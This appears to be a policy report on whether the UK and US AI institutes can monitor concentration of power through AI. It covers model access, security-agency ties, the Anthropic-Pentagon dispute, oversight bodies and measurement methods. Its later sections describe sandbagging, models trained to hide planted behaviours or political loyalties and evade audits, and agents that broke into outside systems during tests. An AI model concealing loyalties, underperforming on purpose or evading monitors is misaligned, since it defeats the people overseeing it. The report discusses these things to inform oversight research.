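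On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Two days earlier the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That may be true if American testers had finished with Astra before the British started. In that case, the policy would delay UK AISI's access but not necessarily end it. Politico relied on unnamed sources, but Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

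The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said he was confident that testing would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Reuters, in The Indian Express).

| Model | Released or announced | Did UK AISI have it beforehand? |
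|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly held back for a US review |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Testing under way by 12 October |

Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from such models. The 12 October announcement does not establish that the institute regained full access. The only model Narayan named comes from Google, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute may well have received those two companies' newest models too, but he didn't say so.

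### Two switches

A company can end the institute's access by declining to provide its next model, and the US government can end it by asking or ordering the company to decline. Outsiders can't always tell which has happened. Months after the launch of Mythos 5.1, nobody has publicly established whether Anthropic acted on its own judgement or at the government's request.

The Americans had legitimate reasons for caution. AI agents had broken into outside systems during several companies' tests, and UK AISI had disclosed in the summer that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. A government might reasonably want to secure its own networks before giving even an ally access to such a model. But the senior official's quoted explanation was simply that the companies are American.

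Critics drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out in May 2024 that UK AISI could test a model only if the company agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

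Newton-Rex's remedy would address a company's power to cut off access, but not the US government's. Parliament could require any developer selling in Britain to submit its models for testing, and a company that valued the British market would probably comply. But if the US government forbade the company to show a model to foreigners, the company would have to break one country's law, and would almost certainly obey the country where its staff and data centres are. It might then stop selling that model in Britain. A British law would still be worth having for the ordinary case, in which a company finds testing inconvenient.

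No such law is close. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September, promising only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His October speech included plans for reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the speech contained no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers", and that the reporting duty might fall only on victims, such as hospitals and power companies (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

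If UK AISI's access were cut off, it could still test open-weight models, which neither a company nor a government can take back. The institute estimated in July that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its testers can also buy access to most closed models once they are on sale. They would learn of a dangerous skill months late, which would make it harder to prevent attacks but matter much less for annual monitoring reports. They would no longer be able to see how far a company's unreleased models were ahead of publicly available ones.

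The US centre is less likely to lose access in either way, because a developer that refused it would be defying a government that can cut off its foreign customers. Some campaigners want this pressure written into law. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked for a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies. For now, Lutnick and the White House hold this power, and it helps the centre only as long as they want its results. If the centre's staff asked a company for evidence about a system built for the President, the same officials could tell the company not to answer.

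### What a loaned model leaves out

RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which adds an interface, data, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. The same model can be part of many systems with very different risks. Suppose UK AISI tests a model and finds it harmless, and a ministry then connects it to tax, police and immigration records and lets one office give it instructions. The test result would still be correct, but it would not show what the ministry had done.

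An institute monitoring concentration of power would need to know about internal deployment, meaning how a company uses its own models before or instead of selling them. UK AISI has seen a little of this. In July it described how its staff had attacked the internal tools that frontier AI companies use to catch their own AI agents misbehaving. These tools are meant to catch agents that disobey, so they would probably miss one that obeys an executive who is abusing his position.

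METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has recently seen more. In October it reported on how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which is close to what a monitor would want to know about a company's internal lead. Anthropic blacked out parts of the published version. When Byrne asked for the full text, Anthropic refused because the missing passages could help other developers move faster. On 4 December Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for it again on a confidential basis, with a deadline of 11 December. Anthropic's worry about publication is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a committee that keeps the report private. Byrne's request was not binding, though. A Commons committee can formally order people to produce documents, but the House has little practical means of punishing a refusal,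 especially by a company based in San Francisco.

American state law goes somewhat further on internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to summarize, for the state's emergency office, how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The public cannot request these summaries. The Act also defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident, so a company could comply without mentioning that its chief executive had reserved the model for his allies. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models.

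The monitor would also want to know how a company allocates its computing power. If a developer moved most of it from paying customers to a project that only a few people could see, that would be one of the earliest signs of trouble, and it would be hard to hide from anyone with access to the accounts. Biden's executive order came closest to requiring such reports. It told the Commerce Department to make developers report their largest training runs, and to make owners of very large computing clusters report their location and capacity. These reports would not have shown how a company divided its computing power among projects, and the requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. No British or American law now gives outsiders a right to this information.

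Government contracts are the easiest of these to obtain. Freedom of information laws in both countries let anyone request them, and both governments publish notices of many awards. A notice typically gives the supplier, the price and a short description, which is enough to count purchases but rarely to tell whether the software replaces officials who could refuse an order. Agencies can withhold the rest, as the National Cyber Director's office did with its messages about trusted partners. State auditors can see more than the public.

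The institutes have the most difficulty seeing the models that companies adapt for defence and intelligence customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. That is reasonable, since analysts need help with classified documents, but a monitor would have to find out what else a customised model no longer refuses and whose orders it follows. Testing the public version can't reveal this, and neither country gives outside testers a legal right to examine the customised one.

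### Applying the test of access

Both institutes currently fail the test. They examine models that companies lend them, and they have no regular source of information about how ministries and agencies use AI. UK AISI comes closer to passing for companies because it has worked inside several of them, but it depends on the goodwill of a foreign government and of the firms it would be reporting on.

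UK AISI is weak at monitoring its own government's conduct, but Washington isn't the cause. The British state already holds its own contracts, staffing figures and lists of software. Government teams using frontier models have also found more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, and Narayan has promised to extend this work urgently. Officials can't look for flaws in a system they don't know about, so the work should give the Cabinet Office, where UK AISI now sits, a better list of the government's systems. The Prime Minister could order departments to add which decisions each system makes and who can overrule it, and give the institute the result. No American official could prevent this, although any later prime minister could stop it.

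## Can an institute that works with security agencies report on them?

The Prime Minister could order every ministry to tell UK AISI how it uses AI, but he would probably exempt the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. These bodies matter most to a monitor of power concentration, because they can watch people and use force against them, and they keep much of their work secret. Both institutes already work with them, but the agencies decide what their partners may repeat, so an institute could learn of a dangerous use of AI and be unable to make it public.

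### Britain: partners, staff and a job advert

In his 2025 letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that the institute works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, as well as the defence laboratory and the Home Office, and draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer lists the NCSC partnership among the reasons UK AISI seems to have more influence across government than its American counterpart.

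Staff have also moved between GCHQ and the institute. Adam Beaumont was GCHQ's chief AI officer before he became the institute's interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his arrival would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. His official biography, *Interim Director*, says his work at GCHQ included speeding up the responsible adoption of AI across the intelligence community. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

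For almost a year, a report on GCHQ's use of AI would have needed the approval of Beaumont, who had promoted that use and was about to return to the agency. There is no sign that he softened anything, and nobody had asked the institute to examine GCHQ. He also knew far more than most outsiders about how such an agency uses models.

His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology founder and government adviser, but the post itself links him to the agencies. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for the job, *Director AISI*, makes the director responsible for "engagement with the national security community" and for acting as a trusted contact on highly sensitive issues. It mentions maintaining independence when it describes work with foreign governments and AI developers, but not in connection with the security agencies. It does ask for someone who can hold difficult positions with senior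 people when the evidence requires it, which would be useful in a monitor.

### Washington: the NSA director decides

Lutnick's 2025 list required the US centre to run evaluations with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Since June 2026 those agencies have been in charge of the most sensitive tests. Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. The NSA director then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

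The order never mentions the centre. The director of NIST, who is now also the centre's acting head, must be consulted on the design of the test and the voluntary framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult him about which models to designate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that designation may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

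Giving the NSA this job is defensible because it knows more about breaking into networks than any civilian agency, and Hickok's point about adversaries learning from the test applies. However, the order covers only cyber capabilities, and the wider trend is harder to justify on those grounds. In the same week, the White House published a national-security memo whose section on AI threats names security officials but not the centre, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article also cites analysts who doubt that the centre would keep sharing findings with the public if security agencies took more control. The centre reportedly halted its publications almost immediately afterwards.

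The Super Intelligence Force gives intelligence officials a further role. Trump's announcement, reproduced by ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
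- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC;
- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

None of them comes from the Commerce Department, and the force reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, describes a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. Kupor's presence is relevant to monitoring because his office holds the staffing records that would show where AI has replaced federal officials. No known part of the charter requires him to examine those records, and the force's findings, due around the beginning of February 2027, go first to the President, who would have ordered any such replacement.

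Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, knows a great deal about military AI. But a monitor would need to examine its AI more than any other department's, so moving the centre there would create a worse conflict of interest than the one at Commerce.

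### How a finding gets stuck

Suppose an institute's staff help an intelligence agency test an AI agent that picks people for investigation. They discover that one office can change the agent's instructions without anyone else seeing the change. That would be an adverse finding, and these are the obstacles to publishing it:

1. The staff learned the fact from secret documents, so whatever they write from them is secret too. It makes no difference that the conclusion fits into one sentence and would tell a foreign spy very little.
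2. To publish, they need the consent of the agency that supplied the documents. If the agency refuses on security grounds, outsiders have no way to check whether the grounds are good.
3. Staff who keep pressing can lose their security clearances. American courts have rarely questioned such decisions since 1988, when the Supreme Court left them largely to the executive. An evaluator without a clearance can't do this part of the job at all.
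4. If the institute publishes anyway, or even threatens to, the agency can stop inviting it. The institute would lose a customer for its results, a source of expert staff and its only view of the agency's systems.

The first two rules are reasonable, since agencies would not share information that their partners could publish. But the combination lets an agency control the release of findings about itself. This can happen without anyone behaving improperly. An institute's managers would usually see the problem in advance and choose a different project, so there would be no suppressed report for a parliamentary committee to ask about.

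None of this prevents reports about companies, such as the two institutes' assessment of Kimi K3, because the agencies are not the subject.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over what a security department may do with a commercial model became public, which is rare. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

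On 27 February Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, ordered the company's products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The reason was almost certainly Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. In an order of 8 April, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington called that refusal "the impetus" for Hegseth's decision.

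Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. A district court in California ruled for the company on 27 August. It found that one of the statutes covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary and does not apply to a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

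The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive was irrelevant. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

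On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

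A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that if a company can decide which lawful military operations its software will support, an unelected executive has a veto over an elected government, which is also a concentration of power. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

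His assurance may have been sincere, but "all lawful purposes" can cover a great deal. American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes those records easy to search. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers AI tools add. The digital rights group EFF (2026) welcomed Anthropic's win in California but argued that Congress had left Americans' privacy to closed-door contract talks between the military and a company. EFF is right, because if suppliers' contracts are the main restraint on a use of AI, the restraint lasts only until the government finds a more willing supplier. The September ruling also makes refusal more expensive.

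### Did either institute comment, or could it have?

Neither institute is known to have commented, and no AI institute had filed a brief in the Washington case by 22 April. Those who had filed included retired military officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, trade associations and Catholic theologians.

Part of the dispute was technical, concerning which tasks Claude refused, how often, and whether Anthropic could change a model already running on a classified network. The US centre had relevant skills, as its staff routinely measure refusals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, Hegseth told lawmakers that he had relied on a risk analysis and the views of senior personnel. The centre is not known to have contributed to either.

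The centre, a Commerce Department unit, could hardly have volunteered test results that undermined Hegseth's case. The Justice Department speaks for the government in court, and publishing the results would have contradicted a cabinet secretary during a lawsuit. The centre was also in a weak position that spring. Collin Burns lost the directorship in April, reportedly over his past at Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it simply chose someone else while he was still joining. On either account, a successor would have hesitated to help Anthropic.

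UK AISI is part of the British government, which was not involved in the case, and no known rule would have stopped it from publishing general research on how reliably models refuse surveillance tasks. But it needed access to Anthropic's models and the US government's goodwill, and taking sides would have risked both, so staying out was sensible. It would be more awkward for the institute to ask what terms GCHQ and the British armed forces have accepted or demanded from AI companies, and nobody has given it the job of finding out.

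The Pentagon did have to inform Congress, and its notice went to the leaders of both chambers and several committees, including those for the armed services and intelligence, whose members can see classified material. But the notice came after the decision and concerned the ban on Anthropic. The Pentagon did not have to explain in it what it wanted to do with Claude.

### Only insiders can see the uses that matter most

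The best defence of the institutes' ties to security agencies is that a monitor without security clearances would miss almost everything important. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, Claude was running on classified networks, and the public learned about the disputed terms because the talks collapsed and the company spoke out. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, a university or charity would have had little more than a contract notice to study. Working with agencies also builds trust, which makes them more willing to share information.

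This argument is right about access. It doesn't follow that the cleared people should belong to an institute that ministers control and agencies help to staff. Britain and the United States have both created bodies whose purpose is to see secret work and judge it:

| Body | Who appoints and removes its leaders | Who can limit what the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | The Prime Minister appoints a senior judge for three years; removal normally needs a vote of both Houses | The Prime Minister can cut passages from the annual report |
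| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Each House appoints its members from the Prime Minister's nominees and can remove them | The Prime Minister can require cuts, and the report must say if there were any |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | The President nominates and the Senate confirms five members for six years; the President dismissed three in 2025 | Agencies control the classification of what the board has seen |
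| UK AISI | Civil service competition; three years expected, with no legal protection | Ministers |
| US centre | The Commerce Department and the White House | The White House |

The Commissioner, whose office dates from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, is the most encouraging example. Judges who work with the Commissioner must approve most warrants for intrusive surveillance, and the agencies must by law give the office the information it needs. In 2019 the first Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, though a cleared insider, concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully handled data obtained under warrants. But the public learned the details from documents in a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty, after the Home Secretary had given Parliament only a vague account.

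The Commissioner oversees the use of covert powers such as interception and hacking. That remit would probably include an AI system that searches intercepted messages, but probably not a ministry that replaced officials with AI agents under one person's command.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, who can question the heads of the agencies in private. Its main weakness is delay. It sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election, and it did not come out until July 2020. That month the committee's members elected Julian Lewis as chair instead of the candidate Johnson was understood to prefer. Lewis's party expelled him from its parliamentary group for several months but could not remove him as chair. In 2025 the committee complained that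 the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, controlled its staff. UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office.

The American board has fared much worse. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007 to check that counterterrorism respects privacy and civil liberties. Even at full strength, it depended on the agencies to let the public see its work. The Intercept (2017) found that members hurried to finish several classified reports, including a "deep dive" into the CIA, before departures left the board without a quorum. The CIA released parts of the board's work on CIA programmes in 2022, after two senators pressed it to do so.

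On 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). This left one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although staff could continue work already approved. A judge ruled for two of the dismissed members, and the government appealed. The board still lacked a quorum in September 2025, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

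Williams has insisted that the board is "open for business", as quoted by Tech Policy Press, and pointed out that it had lacked a quorum several times before. She has a point, since PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. But she still seems to have been the only member in 2026, and the board can't open projects, so it could not have begun an inquiry into the Pentagon's plans for Claude.

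The board's collapse suggests that the exception the Supreme Court left in *Trump v. Slaughter* would not be enough on its own to protect a new monitor. The board mainly advises and reports, so it resembles the bodies that Congress might still be allowed to protect, but its statute never expressly limited the President's power to dismiss members. A new monitor's founding law would need to include such a limit and let the monitor keep working when seats are empty.

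Britain could use UK AISI's skills without asking it to accuse its own partners. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner already has a Technology Advisory Panel and a right to information from the agencies, and UK AISI has people who can test whether a model obeys hidden instructions. If ministers lent some of them to the Commissioner, any findings would come from a judge whom neither GCHQ nor the Cabinet Office can dismiss. Parliament would have to widen the Commissioner's remit to cover the armed forces' AI systems or the automation of the police. The United States has no comparable official. The nearest equivalents are the congressional intelligence committees, which can demand secret documents but have few technical staff.

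## Does skill in testing AI models carry over to measuring political power?

Skill in testing AI models carries over only in part. Testers from UK AISI or the US centre could tell a judge or a congressional committee what a particular model does. Monitoring power concentration also requires judging whether a parliament, a police force or a company board still controls the people it is supposed to control, which takes different data and a different kind of measurement. Model tests fully cover two of the ten indicators below and partly cover three others.

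### Ten indicators

| Level | Indicator | Data needed | Does a model test supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Persuasiveness compared with human experts | Experiments with participants | Yes |
| Model | Cyber capability | Hacking tasks and practice networks | Yes |
| Model | Hidden loyalty to a person, company or state | The model, and ideally its training data | Partly; audits miss many planted behaviours |
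| Model | Whose orders it obeys, including unlawful ones | The version the customer runs, with its instructions | Partly; testers rarely get that version |
| Company | Lead of the best internal model over the best public one | Both models | Partly; only if the company lends the internal one |
| Company | Share of computing power used by projects few people can see | Internal accounts and usage logs | No |
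| Company | Number of people with unrestricted use of the internal model | Access logs | No |
| State | Share of police, military and civil service work done without a person who could refuse | Staffing records, contracts, lists of systems | No |
| State | How far agencies have merged their data | Lists of databases and of who can search them | No |
| State | Whether courts, parliament and watchdogs can still stop the government | Vacancies, budgets, ignored rulings, expert judgement | No |

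The row on merged data comes from *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems that have helped governments control people under different kinds of regime. The paper found the same features in democracies and autocracies, including mass data integration, merged administrative and military systems, gaps in oversight and overreliance on automation. These features were not necessarily tied to advanced or even accurate AI, but the institutes choose what to test largely by capability. They would not test a mediocre program that matches tax records to protest footage, though a monitor of political power might care about it more than about GPT-6 Astra.

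The company rows are hard for a different reason. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company could build up a large lead through better software alone, without buying noticeably more hardware. Outsiders who track chip purchases would miss this lead, so the monitor has to see how a company divides the computing power it already has.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leading company might make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using its influence to shape regulation. Patent registers and lobbying records would show some of this, but a patent lawyer would interpret them better than someone who tests AI models.

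### Persuasion

UK AISI's work on persuasion is the closest it has come to measuring political power, because a leader who can change minds cheaply needs less force and fewer loyal campaigners.

The first of its two big studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. It also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

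According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, small open-source models with this extra training can rival much larger ones. This is mildly reassuring about concentration of power, because persuasive AI would also be available to a government's opponents if they could afford to train it and reach an audience.

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade for a living. It recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the best could win £1,000.

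| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, against control | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Speed seems to explain the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which claims were false.

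In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's shift had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The humans' shift was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on giving in the fourth experiment. A government would have to keep people talking to its chatbot to keep their support. That is harder than persuading them in one paid conversation, although hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

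Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could concentrate power. Those who can already afford the best systems might gain a further advantage in public debate. If everyone has access instead, the companies that supply the models might gain power, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists against richer rivals.

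An institute could test the suppliers' route fairly directly by asking each leading model to argue both sides of a hundred disputed policies and counting the refusals. This would resemble the US centre's test of whether models repeat official claims, which has so far covered only the Chinese government's claims. Measuring the other route requires information that experiments can't supply, such as which ministry or party runs a chatbot, how many people it reaches and how often.

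The Trends Report describes a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It also describes randomised trials in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones to almost the same extent as people who searched the internet. This doesn't contradict the persuasion studies, because answering a voter's questions is different from trying to win an argument on an owner's instructions.

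In the same report, the best models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. Later models have scored higher. Hacking skill matters to a monitor because a small group could use it to take over other people's systems, but the score does not depend on who controls the model.

The Trends Report also gives trends across more than 30 systems without naming the companies or models. Until then, the UK AI Security Institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so even a report without names was a step towards openness. Leaving out names suits a report on where the technology is heading, but a monitor of power has to name the company that is pulling ahead.

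### Finding hidden loyalties

Ordinary tests are likely to miss a hidden loyalty because the model behaves normally for most users. UK AISI has studied a related kind of concealment called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its staff found no models reasoning about underperforming in more than 2,700 records of past tests, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. Their detection methods got worse on harder tasks. The more promising method, which reads a model's internal activity, worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

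The best public figures on detecting hidden behaviours come from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias against AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary questioning and 58.0% with the best tool. On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. These models may be easier to catch than real ones, because the researchers planted each behaviour with a narrow round of extra training, which tends to leave traces.

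Political loyalties planted in a model may be even harder to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model almost never detected a planted loyalty to a politician unless they already knew whom it favoured. Screening the training data revealed it. A monitor would therefore want a legal right to see training data, and neither institute has that right.

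A monitor would also have to know how little a clean audit proves. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a ministry's system has a hidden loyalty, and it commissions an audit that detects hidden loyalties 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.42 ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If the audit's detection rate is 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. A minister would probably present either result as proof that the system had no hidden loyalty.

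NIST, the US centre's parent body, also has relevant experience. In a government research programme on trojans, also called backdoors, it tested contractors' detection programs on AI models the contractors had never seen, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes. A monitor would benefit from being able to commission audits and check the auditors' competence, and few public bodies can do this.

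### Thirty successes in a hundred runs

Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times on one hacking task and it succeeds 30 times. The estimated success rate p is 0.3, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.3 ± 0.09

so the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for small samples and extreme rates, gives 22% to 40%. If the tester runs the model 10,000 times and it succeeds 3,000 times, the interval shrinks to between 29.1% and 30.9%. Anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

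Now suppose the 100 runs cover ten tasks, with ten runs each, and the model always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven. It still has 30 successes, but the tester wants to know how it would do on hacking tasks in general and has seen only ten of them. For the Trends Report, AISI calculated its standard errors by treating each task's success rate as a single observation. By that method, the interval in this example runs from roughly 0% to 60%. Adding new tasks would narrow it, but running the same ten again would not.

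In both cases, then, the tester knows how to reduce the uncertainty, and the cost is mostly computing time.

### Five experts and one country

Researchers can't run a country 100 times, as they can an AI model, so the main alternative is to ask people who know the country well. The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 experts answer its questions about democratic institutions around the world, and about five of them independently rate each country in each year.

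Suppose a monitor adopts this method and asks five experts how far courts and parliament can stop the police from using an AI system, on a scale of 0 (not at all), 1 (weakly), 2 (somewhat), 3 (mostly) and 4 (fully). If the experts answer 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.6, with a conventional 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.0, which covers nearly everything from "weakly" to "fully".

V-Dem does not simply take the average, because experts use the words differently. As Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, put it, one person's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". Their model assumes that the country has a true value z, which nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives z with some random error, whose typical size σ differs between experts. Each expert also has personal cut-off points τ that separate one category from the next. The probability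 that an expert chooses category k is

F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

where F is a curve, in this example the normal one, that gives the probability of an error smaller than a given size.

Two experts who see a country in the same way may well give different answers if one is stricter than the other. For example, the country's true value might be 0.5, and both experts might have a typical error of 0.5. If the strict expert moves from "somewhat" to "mostly" at 0.8 and the lenient one does so at 0.2, the strict expert has a 27% chance of answering "mostly" or better, and the lenient one has a 73% chance.

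V-Dem needs experts to rate the same cases so that it can estimate how strict each expert is. Some experts rate a second country as well as their own. Since 2016 V-Dem has also asked experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, which require no local knowledge. If one expert consistently rates these lower than the others, V-Dem's statistical model corrects for it. The model also gives more weight to experts who make smaller errors. V-Dem publishes a best estimate for each country with a range of uncertainty.

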